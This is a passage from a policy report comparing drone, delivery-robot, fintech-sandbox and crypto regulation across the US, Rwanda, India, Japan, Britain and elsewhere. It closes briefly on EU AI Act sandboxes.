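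It was doubtful that a policy notice could create such a ban, and many small operators ignored it. One operator, Raphael Pirker, flew a small powered glider around the University of Virginia in October 2011 to take aerial pictures for a client. According to the NTSB's order in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with moving traffic, near a heliport and straight at a person, who had to dodge it. The agency fined him $10,000 for careless or reckless operation of an aircraft.

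Pirker argued that his glider was a model and not an "aircraft". In March 2014 a judge agreed and threw out the fine, reasoning that otherwise the FAA could regulate paper planes. The FAA appealed, which suspended the ruling. In November the NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, decided that an aircraft is any device used for flight. It sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless. He settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting a violation.

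More than three years after the flight, nobody had decided whether the ban on paid flights was lawful. The FAA had charged Pirker with flying dangerously, and the NTSB declined to rule on anything beyond the meaning of "aircraft". A company waiting for the case to clarify the law would have learned only that the FAA could punish reckless flying.

Large and small operators responded differently, as the launch calculation described earlier would predict. Amazon, which had a valuable brand and many other dealings with regulators, applied for permission. SkyPan, a small aerial photography company, flew over New York and Chicago without permission from 2012 to 2014. The FAA proposed a $1.9 million penalty in 2015 and settled for $200,000 in 2017.

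### From exemptions to the 2016 rule

In 2012 Congress ordered the government to write rules for small drones and let it excuse low-risk drones from airworthiness certification in the meantime. The FAA granted the first exemptions in September 2014, to six film and television production companies. It later granted thousands more, for flights within the pilot's sight.

The exemptions were necessary because aviation law was written for aircraft with a pilot on board. When the FAA (2016) issued the small-drone rule, it explained that a 1968 regulation required pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft by looking out of the cockpit, which a pilot on the ground could never do. Anyone flying for hire also normally needed a commercial pilot's certificate, which takes 250 hours of flying time. The FAA conceded that this training did little for drone safety, because it taught people to fly crewed aircraft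 but not what to do when a drone loses its radio link.

The 2016 rule, known as Part 107, replaced most of this with a general permission to fly under fixed conditions. It covers drones under 55 pounds that stay within the pilot's sight and, in most cases, below 400 feet. The aircraft needs no certificate, but the pilot has to pass a knowledge test, which the FAA expected to cost about $150 in all. A company that wants to go beyond these conditions can apply for a waiver. Pilots must report within 10 days any accident that causes a serious injury or at least $500 of property damage.

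These reports can't show how safe the rule made drone flying, because operators don't have to record how many hours they fly. The best-known collisions also involved people who ignored the limits. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The hobbyist was about 2.5 miles away and couldn't see either aircraft. In January 2025 another hobbyist's drone damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. The helicopter and the plane both landed safely.

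### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

A delivery drone has to fly beyond its pilot's sight to be worth using. Ten years after the FAA's Part 107 rules, most American commercial drones still needed an individual waiver to do that, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA describes its method as "crawl-walk-run", using data from small early operations to write later rules. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts seven companies that the agency had certified to carry goods by drone under the rules for small airlines.

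The general rule for these flights, Part 108, is late. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, and the FAA published one in August 2025. The FAA also missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 that an order from President Trump set for the final version (DroneXL, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and that the FAA had still not issued it on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline.

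The main dispute is over who gives way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in much of the low-altitude airspace, though not around airports or over the most crowded areas. Private pilots would have to buy equipment or give up a priority they have always had. The FAA reopened the consultation on this point in January, and government auditors later found gaps in its planning for collision avoidance. So some of the delay comes from a conflict between pilots and drone operators that a faster regulator would also have had to settle.

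### Why Amazon tested abroad

In early 2014, Amazon began asking the FAA for permission to test delivery drones outdoors, and it got permission in March 2015. Five days later Paul Misener, its head of public policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the approved model was already obsolete. He said the FAA had taken more than half a year, while no other country had made Amazon wait longer than one or two months (*Testimony of Paul Misener*, 2015). Other countries also approved a category of drone rather than a single model, so engineers could change the design without applying again. The American approval was stricter than the rules for hobbyists.

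Misener wanted senators to put pressure on the FAA, and his comparison was about tests at rural sites. He also acknowledged that no country where Amazon had warehouses yet allowed commercial drone deliveries. Other countries allowed experiments sooner than the United States did, but not commercial service. Amazon made its first delivery to a British customer near Cambridge in December 2016, then cut much of its British drone team in 2021 without having built a regular service. Its first regular deliveries began in California and Texas in December 2022.

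The American companies that got through the FAA's process have grown quickly. In 2019 Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, became the first certified drone delivery company in the United States. By the end of 2025 it had made more than half a million deliveries, some of them in Australia. Certified companies have still had accidents. In October 2025 two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and Amazon suspended flights there for about two days.

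### Rwanda's strict rules and Zipline's head start

Rwanda had a national drone delivery service years before the United States had anything comparable, even though it regulated drones strictly. Importing a drone required a licence, and security forces could shoot down one that flew without authorisation. Rwanda's 2016 rules kept drones within the pilot's sight and no more than 300 metres away. *Making space for drones* (Lockhart, While and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with officials and operators in 2018, rejects the common explanation that drone companies went to Africa because nobody regulated them there.

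Zipline, an American start-up, began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in the same year, far beyond its operators' sight. The government made this possible by classing Zipline's drones as state aircraft, so the civil rules didn't apply. The aviation authority still tracked every flight, and a steering group that included the military reported to the president's office. The EastAfrican's *Rwanda skies now open for commercial drone flyers* (2018) describes the service as unregulated until 2018, but this is true only in the sense that the ordinary drone rules didn't cover it.

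In January 2018, after watching one company fly for more than a year, Rwanda's officials changed the general rules to allow flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to the World Economic Forum, the rules are performance-based, meaning they set safety requirements and let the operator choose the equipment. For example, a drone must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, but the rules don't specify which sensor it needs. The operator must also get approval from air traffic control, launch from an approved site and keep a direct telephone line open to the controllers.

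A Zipline representative told Lockhart and colleagues that planning and permission took less than two years in Rwanda and would have taken five to ten in most countries. The comparison is the company's guess, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Zipline needed agreement from health, aviation and security officials, and Rwanda's president wanted the project. Government money also helped. Toyota, Airbus and the German drone maker Wingcopter also tried to enter Rwanda, but by 2018 none had matched Zipline's success.

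The service cut the share of stored blood wasted from 6% to 0.3%, although it cost more than delivery by road. Zipline took 2,684 days to complete its first million deliveries worldwide and 699 days to complete its second million (DroneXL, 2026). By May 2026 it had passed 2.3 million deliveries and was making about 3,000 a day (Zipline, 2026). In February it agreed with Rwanda to add a third hub and extend the service to the whole country.

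TechMoran's *Zipline Secures $600M for US Expansion After Surpassing 2M Deliveries* (2026) repeats Zipline's own statement that its drones have flown more than 125 million miles without a serious injury, and that cars would have had hundreds of crashes over the same distance. If the figure is right, the record per mile is very good. But the drones have flown about 57 miles for each delivery, far more than a fully loaded van would drive per parcel, and much of that distance was over thinly populated country. A fair comparison would count injuries per delivery on the same routes.

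### Tanzania's unclear rules

Tanzania, Rwanda's neighbour, took the opposite approach. It had no standard procedure for drone permits until 2017. Project leaders had to win over one ministry after another, though outsiders took the lack of a procedure to mean that anyone could test there. The organisers of a mapping project in Zanzibar, which has its own government within Tanzania, told officials that they would follow the existing procedure for aerial photographs. They made more than 3,000 flights and mapped the whole archipelago for about a tenth of the cost of a 2004 survey by conventional aircraft.

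This worked while the flights were small and within sight. When companies proposed long-distance deliveries, the aviation authority imposed rules modelled on those for crewed aircraft and required military staff to accompany commercial flights. One local operator had spent about $50,000 on equipment that hadn't yet paid for itself, and feared that the state could ban drones the next day. In 2019 the organisers of an international drone competition on Lake Victoria moved their next event to Rwanda, whose rules they considered more flexible.

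Lockhart and colleagues found that Tanzania's regulators were cautious because their one radar station covered only a quarter of the country's airspace and they thought many drone operators didn't understand aviation. Unclear law helped the first experimenters in Tanzania, but clear and strict law was more useful to a company that wanted to build a network, because the company could invest without fearing a sudden ban.

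### India: from a ban to five forms

India's aviation regulator banned all civilian drone flights on 7 October 2014 until it could issue guidelines. The reasons in its notice, quoted in The Hindu, included crowded airspace over cities, security threats and the lack of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. The regulator was therefore partly waiting for another authority. It had still not issued the guidelines by March 2016, when Srinivasan, Reddy and Kumar (2016) reviewed the policy. Wedding photographers and even police forces flew drones despite the ban.

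Rules that took effect in December 2018 ended the ban but required permission at every stage. An operator needed approval for the drone's radio equipment, then an identification number, then an operator's permit, as Conventus Law (2018) describes. An online system also had to authorise flights, under a policy called "no permission, no take-off", and the drone's own software was supposed to keep it on the ground until the authorisation arrived.

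New rules in March 2021 were little better. Start-ups and researchers complained about paperwork, needing permission for every flight and having too few zones to fly in freely, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The government replaced the rules that August. Mukul reports in *India's new drone rules* that the replacement cut the number of forms from 25 to five and the number of fees from 72 to four. Operators no longer need permission to fly in large "green zones", and the take-off lock is optional unless the government decides to require it, according to the National Law Review. Lexology's *Drone Regulation 2026* (2025) puts the maximum fine at 100,000 rupees (about $1,100).

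India's national culture can't have changed much in those seven years, but its rules moved from a complete ban to one of the more liberal systems. Growth has been modest so far. India had about 29,500 registered drones in January 2025, while the United States had more than 800,000 that year. The rules may be too recent for the comparison to mean much, and India's restrictions on drone imports, in place since 2022, have also raised prices.

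### Europe and Japan

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. EU officials proposed the system in 2015, and it has applied since the end of 2020.

- **Open:** Drones under 25 kilograms that stay within sight and below 120 metres need no authorisation for the flight, though most operators must register.
- **Specific:** Riskier flights, including most of those beyond the pilot's sight, need authorisation from a national authority. The operator submits a risk assessment that follows a published method.
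- **Certified:** The most dangerous uses, such as carrying passengers, face requirements like those for crewed aircraft.

For ordinary paid work, Europe's open category and America's Part 107 have similar effects. They differ more from Europe's specific category, where applicants know what evidence to bring. In Stern's study, this kind of guidance was associated with faster approvals for American medical devices. Manna, an Irish company, had made more than 200,000 drone deliveries by 2025, mostly in the suburbs of Dublin.

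Japan had almost no drone law when a man opposed to nuclear power landed a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office in April 2015. Staff found it about two weeks later, on 22 April. The incident exposed a gap in Japanese aviation law, which didn't restrict small drones at low altitude away from airports. By December a new law required permission to fly over densely populated districts, at night, beyond the pilot's sight or close to people.

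The government then relaxed these limits in numbered stages. In 2018 it allowed drones to fly beyond the pilot's sight over uninhabited areas without observers on the ground. In December 2022, more than seven years after the incident, it legalized such flights over populated areas, known as Level 4. Level 4 flights require a certified drone, a licensed pilot and approval of the operation. Japan Post made the first one in March 2023, in the mountain town of Okutama in western Tokyo.

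Japan has had a general legal route for these flights for four years. The United States still has none, but American companies deliver far more by drone because the FAA approved them one at a time. As with driverless cars in Germany and Japan, a legal route doesn't help much until a company has a business that can use it.

### Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry food or parcels at about walking speed. Unlike drones, they can't fall on anyone or hit an airliner. They mainly endanger pedestrians, especially disabled people. In 2019 the University of Pittsburgh paused a robot trial after a student who used a wheelchair said a robot had blocked the kerb ramp while she was crossing a busy road.

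In April 2017 the start-up Marble began delivering restaurant meals by robot in San Francisco. No rule mentioned such machines, and the company took this to mean they were allowed. Employees walked beside the robots, but residents and pedestrian groups complained that companies were using public pavements for private profit. A city supervisor, Norman Yee, proposed a complete ban. In December the city decided to issue permits for testing only, with at most three robots per company and nine citywide. The robots had to stay in certain industrial districts, travel under 3 miles per hour, and have an operator within 30 feet. Postmates, a delivery company, received the first permit in August 2019.

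The restrictions had little effect on the delivery robot industry because other places welcomed the robots. Virginia and Idaho legalised them in 2017, and Starship, a company with Estonian roots, moved onto university campuses, where it needed only one landowner's permission. By October 2025 Starship had more than 2,700 robots in several countries and had made over nine million deliveries. Serve Robotics, which began as part of Postmates, had about 2,000 robots in American cities by the end of that year. Like Uber in Arizona, these companies could treat a ban in one city as a small loss.

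Japan has used special zones to test robots since 2003, when the government let Fukuoka relax traffic rules so that researchers could try walking robots on public pavements. From 2011 the city of Tsukuba used a similar zone to test Segways. Companies testing delivery robots initially needed a police road permit for each trial. Japan Post ran one of the first trials on public roads in Tokyo in October 2020. Since a revised traffic law took effect in April 2023, operators have only had to notify the local authorities in advance. The robots may travel at up to 6 kilometres per hour.

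South Korea's traffic law classed delivery robots as vehicles and so banned them from pavements, a typical result of the "positive" regulation that Korean presidents have criticised. In December 2019 the robot maker Robotis got an exemption for trials in Seoul through a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial under relaxed rules). Early exemptions required a person to accompany each robot, so companies could test the machine but not whether it saved labour. Amended laws in October and November 2023 let certified robots use pavements.

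| | First use on public pavements | What the law did next | Time to legal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **San Francisco** | Paid deliveries from April 2017, without a permit | City allowed only small tests from December 2017 | Service came first, then restrictions |
| **Japan** | Delivery trial in October 2020 | National law allowed service from April 2023 | 2.5 years |
| **South Korea** | Exemption for trials in December 2019 | National law allowed certified robots from November 2023 | Nearly 4 years |

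Marble reached customers immediately but lost its market within eight months, while Japanese and Korean companies waited longer and then gained access to a whole country. By the end of 2025, though, no company in either country had announced a fleet close in size to Starship's or Serve's. Companies that launched early in permissive places have had more time to improve their robots and cut costs. Labour costs, investment and the density of convenience stores in Tokyo and Seoul could also explain some of the gap.

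No federal rule requires American operators to report accidents involving pavement robots. The Pittsburgh incident became public because the student wrote about it. We therefore can't say whether Japan's slower introduction prevented any injuries.

### Does a country's approach hold across sectors?

The same three technologies fall under different defaults within each country.

| | Cars | Paid flights with small drones, early 2014 | Delivery robots on pavements |
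|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Maker certifies the car | Banned without FAA authority | No federal rule; states and cities decide |
| **Japan** | Ministry approves the model | Mostly unregulated at low altitude away from airports | Police permits for trials until 2023, notification since |
| **United Kingdom** | National authority approves the model | Permission from the aviation regulator | No specific law; Starship has operated since 2018 with local councils' agreement |

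In early 2014, a Japanese photographer could sell drone pictures more freely than an American one. Japanese farmers had also used unmanned helicopters to spray rice fields since around 1990, under guidelines from the agriculture ministry, and had more than 2,000 in service by the early 2010s. The FAA first allowed one of these models, made by Yamaha, to spray American crops in 2015. For about 25 years, Japanese companies in this industry proceeded while American ones waited, the opposite of what national stereotypes would suggest.

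The American differences come from statutes. Congress required aircraft and pilots to have certificates before they fly, and the legal definition of "aircraft" is broad enough to cover small drones as well as airliners. Congress gave NHTSA no power to approve cars in advance, and it passed no law on pavement robots. Danger alone doesn't explain the differences, because cars kill around 40,000 Americans a year and small drones kill almost none.

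Larouche and Yu guessed that attitudes to innovation vary less between countries in one sector than between sectors in one country. The evidence from drones partly supports this. The aviation authorities in all these countries came to require some form of approval for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and they all work with ICAO's standards. But approval times varied widely. Zipline needed less than two years in Rwanda, Japan took more than seven years to open its cities to these flights, and the United States is still writing its general rule.

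Outcomes also depended on political support, not only on which agency was in charge. In both Rwanda and Tanzania, a civil aviation authority that followed ICAO standards regulated drones, but Rwanda's president backed the project and made the other ministries cooperate. Political support also explains how India could replace its drone rules within five months after years of delay.

Some national habits persist across sectors, mainly in how a country changes its law. Japan and South Korea tend to run supervised trials and then pass a national statute, as Japan did with both drones and pavement robots. In the United States, companies dealt with exemptions, an appeal over a $10,000 fine and dozens of separate state and city laws. A company launching a new product can learn more about whether it needs permission from the statute that covers the product than from the country's reputation, although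 that reputation may help it guess how the rules will change.

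## What does fintech show, with and without sandboxes?

Fintech, short for financial technology, includes payment apps, online lenders and cryptocurrency exchanges. Many fintech regulators have tried regulatory sandboxes as a middle course between making firms wait for permission and letting them proceed until forbidden. In a sandbox, a firm tests a product on a limited number of real customers before it has to meet all the usual rules. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. Sandboxes seem to help a small number of start-ups, but there is little sign that they bring many cautious firms to market. Where financial services grew before there were rules for them, as online lending did in China, customers bore most of the losses.

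### How the British sandbox works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, opened the first sandbox in 2016. A British start-up normally needs the FCA's authorisation before it can serve customers. The sandbox lets it serve a few customers while it works out how the rules apply.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions. The product must be for the British market, be new, benefit consumers and be ready to test. The firm must also need the sandbox, for example because its product doesn't easily fit the existing rules. Having a large compliance department counts against it. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes what happens next:

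1. **Screening:** Staff take two to three weeks to decide whether an application deserves a full assessment. A firm can't appeal if they turn it down.
2. **Assessment:** A panel of senior officials decides within 8 to 12 weeks.
3. **Preparation:** The firm spends about four weeks agreeing the tests and safeguards with a case officer. If it needs authorisation, it applies for a restricted version that covers only the test.
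4. **Testing:** The firm serves real customers for about six months.
5. **Exit:** Within three months the firm reports its results to the FCA. If it wants to carry on, it applies to have the restrictions lifted.

The safeguards depend on the product. In early tests of automated financial advice, qualified human advisers often checked what the software recommended, according to CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation*. One firm sent customers their reports immediately but told them not to act until a second message arrived.

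Admission to the FCA's sandbox has become harder. The FCA (2026) reports that it accepted 166 of the 501 firms that applied to its first seven rounds, between 2016 and 2021. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142. The most common reasons for refusal that year were no need for support (59%) and too little innovation (58%), according to the FCA's *Theme 4*.

### Does entering the sandbox help a firm?

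The best-known study is *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), a team of economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, and a university co-author. They asked whether entering the British sandbox helped firms raise money, using data on investments in British fintech firms from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five rounds, and 56 of them were start-ups with enough data to study.

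The FCA tries to pick good firms for its sandbox, so simply comparing them with outsiders would be misleading. Cornelli and colleagues therefore first compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. Since the FCA eventually chose all of them, its selection can't easily explain a difference between the two groups. The researchers then matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender.

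Both comparisons gave almost the same result. Firms raised about 15% more capital after they entered the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 for the average deal. Only about 6% of firms raised money in any given quarter, and entering the sandbox increased a firm's chance of doing so by about three percentage points. The effect was largest in the first few quarters and disappeared after about two years.

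The change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret than the 15%. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. A percentage calculated this way depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars. They did find similar results with methods designed for data with many zeros. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version, also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

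Small and young firms gained most, and the share of foreign and first-time investors rose. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from a case officer explaining the rules to people who don't know them.

### Better firms, or better results?

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same British sandbox and found that firms did not raise capital more often after entering it. They matched each sandbox firm with one similar outsider. The sandbox firms averaged 22 employees against the outsiders' 11, and more of them raised capital in a typical quarter (17% against 13%). But the share of sandbox firms raising capital was slightly higher before they entered (20%) than afterwards (16%). Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox firms' advantage comes more from the FCA selecting stronger firms than from the sandbox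 itself.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. With only 38 sandbox firms in their fundraising data, Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entry lowered the chance of raising money by about 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The three-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range.

Neither study can fully separate the sandbox's effect from the timing of entry. A start-up probably applies when it is nearly ready to sell something, which is also when it needs investors. Firms that enter a year later are at an earlier stage and may not be looking for money yet. Cornelli and colleagues show that funding wasn't already rising faster before entry, but the same pattern would appear if firms simply began raising money when they entered.

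Investors may also treat admission as the regulator's endorsement, even though the FCA tells firms not to apply for one. The money arrived soon after entry, mostly before firms could have had much to show from their tests, which Cornelli and colleagues interpret as a sign that admission certifies a firm's quality. The Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) reports that several sandbox firms likewise said admission gave them "legitimacy" with partners and clients.

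If admission to a sandbox works as a certificate, firms left out may find it harder to compete. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), an American law professor's review of the first ten years of sandboxes, raises the concern that governments are "picking winners". *The Sandbox Paradox*, from the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, warns of favouritism between regulators and the firms they admit. So the objection comes from critics who want more regulation as well as those who want less.

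Hellmann and colleagues found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money a year later. Competitors may have learned from the sandbox firm what the FCA would accept. The evidence on fundraising is weak, though, because the researchers checked nine quarters and found a clear effect in only one.

Allen mainly objects that these studies measure benefits to firms and not to customers, which Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore don't know whether people who bought products from sandbox firms were better or worse off than other customers.

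### Sandboxes that ask different things of firms

Sandboxes differ in how much a firm must do before it can start.

| | What the firm does | What the regulator does | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK, since 2016** | Applies, then tests under a restricted authorisation | Selects firms and gives each a case officer | 168 firms accepted by the end of 2022 |
| **Singapore, since 2016** | Applies | Relaxes particular rules for that firm | More than 30 applications in the early years |
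| **Australia, 2016–2020** | Notifies the regulator and starts | Steps in only if the firm breaks the conditions | Five users at one count |
| **Australia, since 2020** | Applies | Grants or refuses a standard exemption within 30 days | 19 of 103 applicants accepted |
| **Japan, since 2018** | Submits a plan for a test | Approves the plan, then reviews the law | 33 plans by March 2025 |
| **South Korea, since 2019** | Applies for an exemption from a particular rule | Grants it for up to two years, renewable once | More than 800 projects in four years |

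Australia's first sandbox came closest to treating the law's silence as permission. A firm within the limits only had to notify the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), and didn't have to show that its product was new or useful. Yet only five firms were using it and about 20 had asked about it, according to Money Management's *Just five firms using ASIC's sandbox*, which appears to describe this version. A firm still had to arrange compensation for customers and would eventually need a licence, so skipping the application saved it only part of the work.

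Since 2020 Australian firms have had to apply to use the sandbox, although the exemption starts automatically if ASIC doesn't answer within 30 days. A firm can test for up to two years with total customer exposure of no more than A$5 million. It doesn't have to report anything, and nobody at ASIC supervises it. When the test ends, the firm must apply for a licence like any newcomer. An industry body called the scheme a "bridge to nowhere". Of the 16 firms that have left the sandbox, 12 appear to have closed and only one has obtained its own financial services licence.

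Many start-ups fail anyway, and because ASIC didn't track the firms, nobody knows how many failed because of the rules. The Australian Treasury's review also warns against judging a sandbox by how many firms it admits, since one important product may matter more than dozens of minor ones. *Government backs Enhance Regulatory Sandbox overhaul* (Vucago, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government agreed to repeal the sandbox law and let ASIC design a replacement with closer links to licensing.

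Japan's sandbox lets firms in any industry, not only finance, run tests, whereas the Gray Zone Elimination System only tells a firm whether a rule applies. The tests usually have to comply with existing law, so officials help firms design ones that do. Japanese law treated electric scooters as motorised bicycles, which need a driving licence on public roads, so the scooter company Luup ran its 2019 test on a university campus. In another test, a firm notified debtors by text message but also sent the certified letters that the law required. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat lists 33 sandbox plans and marks only one as using a special exemption.

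According to Yamamoto and Kusu's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2025), these tests exist because officials won't change a rule without data, and the rule stops firms from collecting it. Luup's case shows that a test can lead to a rule change, although slowly. Parliament created a new class of small scooter in April 2022, and the change took effect in July 2023, almost four years after the campus test. Riders aged 16 and over no longer need a licence, and the speed limit is 20 kilometres per hour. A campus has little traffic, and later trials on public roads, under a separate exemption scheme, tested scooters among cars.

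Japanese firms have used the sandbox even less than the total suggests. The government counts 152 participating organisations, but 113 of them were estate agents in a single test of electronic documents for rental contracts. The law has allowed such documents since 2022. Seven of the other 32 plans were much like one another, each testing blockchain (a shared digital ledger) for legal notices when claims change hands. The government approved 11 plans in 2019 and none in 2024.

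South Korea's sandbox is much larger. A firm can also ask whether any rule applies to its product, and if the authorities don't reply within 30 days, it may assume that none does. Some exemptions have become permanent law. For example, food law barred restaurants from sharing a kitchen until the end of 2021, when an amendment prompted by sandbox trials took effect. But by early 2023 the government had changed the underlying rules for only a minority of the approved projects. The firms behind the rest depended on exemptions that would expire.

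### Do sandboxes move firms that would otherwise wait?

The clearest evidence that unclear rules hold firms back comes from firms that turned out not to need a sandbox. Half of the first 30 or so applicants in Singapore learned that they could launch without it, according to OpenGov Asia. ASIC told some Australian firms the same thing. These firms had apparently held back from something the law already allowed, and needed only a simple answer to go ahead. In October 2025, Singapore's government was still listing the lack of need for a sandbox as a reason for turning applicants away, Mondo Visione reports.

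The firms with the strongest habit of caution mostly stay out of sandboxes. No established financial institution has applied to Australia's current sandbox, partly because it excludes services that a firm's existing licence already covers. In 2025, 87% of firms applying to the FCA's sandbox or its related advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. As the launch calculation earlier in the report suggests, a start-up has less to lose and may not have planned to wait long before launching.

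Sandboxes don't always save much time either. A British firm spends roughly 14 to 19 weeks on screening, assessment and preparation, and may then need a restricted authorisation. The FCA aims to decide complete applications for full authorisation within six months. In Australia, sandbox testing can even delay a full launch. Singapore tried to shorten the wait with Sandbox Express, which sets standard conditions for simpler products and is meant to let firms start within 21 days (Allen & Gledhill, 2019).

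No study has examined what applicants would have done without a sandbox. A good start would be to check what happened to the firms that the FCA refused. If most of them launched anyway, the sandbox mainly helps firms that would have gone ahead without it.

### China's lending platforms

China let online lending grow for years with no specific rules. The first peer-to-peer (P2P) platform opened in 2007. These platforms matched savers who wanted more interest than banks paid with people and small businesses that couldn't get bank loans. Platforms didn't need a licence, and in 2014 the government publicly encouraged internet finance. By late 2015 about 3,500 platforms were operating, by one industry count.

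Many platforms pooled savers' money, promised fixed returns and paid old lenders with money from new ones, instead of matching lenders with borrowers. In early 2016 police said one platform, Ezubao, had taken about 50 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) from some 900,000 people, mostly for projects that didn't exist. That August regulators banned pooling and guaranteed returns, and told platforms to register with local authorities and keep customers' money in banks.

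The new rules came too late for most platforms, whose business already depended on practices the rules prohibited. Hundreds collapsed in the summer of 2018, and local authorities never completed the promised registration. In August 2020 China's chief banking regulator said that savers were still waiting for more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion). By November no platforms were left.

P2P lending shows why the permissive approach works badly when harm takes time to appear. A platform that pays old lenders with new lenders' money looks healthy until new money stops coming in, and by then a regulator can't undo the harm with a recall. A sandbox's limits would have capped the losses. But no regulator could have assigned a case officer to each of 3,500 platforms, so a simple cap on deposits for every unlicensed platform would have been more practical.

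In Britain, where the first P2P platform opened in 2005, the leading platforms asked for regulation, and the FCA began to regulate them in 2014. British platforms still failed, including Lendy, which collapsed in 2019 while its customers had more than £160 million in outstanding loans. The British market was much smaller than China's, so the difference in losses between the two countries doesn't measure the effect of the rules.

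### American crypto law, one lawsuit at a time

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied an old test to cryptocurrencies instead of writing new rules. Under a 1946 Supreme Court decision, an investment counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Anyone who sells a security to the public must normally register it with the SEC. From 2017 the SEC argued that many crypto tokens met this test, and it sued companies that hadn't registered.

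Court decisions suggest that US securities law was unclear for crypto firms, although Gary Gensler, who led the SEC from 2021 to early 2025, said that it was clear and that the firms weren't following it. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that the company Ripple hadn't sold securities when it sold its tokens to the public on exchanges. Less than three weeks later another judge in the same court rejected that reasoning in a different case. Ripple paid a $125 million penalty for its direct sales to institutions. In August 2025 Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals, so the case ended after almost five years without a higher court settling the question.

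Firms also learned from lawsuits not to consult regulators before launching a product. In 2021 Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, told the SEC about a planned product that would pay customers interest for lending out their crypto. The SEC threatened to sue, and Coinbase dropped the plan. BlockFi and Celsius were already selling similar accounts. BlockFi paid $100 million in penalties in 2022, and Celsius went bankrupt that July, owing customers about $4.7 billion. The SEC had good reason to worry about these products, but it stopped the one company that had consulted it first and only later stopped the others.

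In 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules for crypto. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023, denied the petition that December and dropped the lawsuit in February 2025, after a change of president. A company that had waited since 2017 for the SEC to clarify the law would have lost years of business. The companies that went ahead did very well if they survived, but some customers of the ones that failed lost money.

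Regulators can also promise not to pursue firms for a limited time. When ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, updated its guidance on digital assets, it promised not to take action against crypto firms that were moving towards a licence, and later extended the deadline to 30 September 2026. It reports about 30 licence applications since October 2025. Firms that applied faced almost no expected sanction under the promise, while the rest still faced the threat of enforcement.

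### Japan's exchanges and the customers of FTX

Japanese firms began trading cryptocurrency without waiting for permission. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, operated without specific regulation. It collapsed in February 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, most of them belonging to customers, then worth roughly $450 million in total. Japan responded with one of the first national licensing systems. Since April 2017, exchanges have had to register with the Financial Services Agency and keep customers' assets separate from their own.

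The new law let existing exchanges continue while officials considered their applications. One of them, Coincheck, lost about ¥58 billion ($530 million) of customers' tokens to hackers in January 2018. Japan then tightened the rules again, and since 2020 exchanges have had to keep at least 95% of customers' crypto in offline storage and hold enough crypto of their own to cover the rest.

FTX, a large exchange based in the Bahamas, went bankrupt in November 2022 after lending customers' deposits to a trading firm with the same owner. Earlier that year it had bought a registered Japanese exchange, which became FTX Japan. Japanese law required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate, so those assets didn't become part of the bankruptcy. FTX Japan reopened withdrawals on 21 February 2023, and customers could take out everything they had. Customers of the main exchange waited until February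 2025 for the first payments, which were based on prices from November 2022, although bitcoin's price had since risen more than fivefold.

Japan's rules protect customers better against an exchange's owner than against thieves. In May 2024 hackers stole about ¥48 billion from DMM Bitcoin, another registered exchange. Its parent group covered the loss, so customers did not bear it. The rules also left customers with far fewer tokens to choose from than foreign exchanges offered, because an industry body vetted new tokens before Japanese exchanges could list them.

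Licensing can also deter firms from applying. In Britain, where crypto firms must register with the FCA, City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* reports 13 approvals in the year to April 2026, more than twice as many as in 2024. Yet applications fell from 27 to 22, and City AM suggests that earlier refusals may have put firms off. A regulator's reputation may therefore affect firms for some time after its policy changes.

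### The AI Act's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join another country's. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026 that also delayed other parts of the Act, moved it to 2 August 2027. Spain started early with a pilot. It chose 12 AI systems to take part in 2025 and has since published practical guides based on the results.

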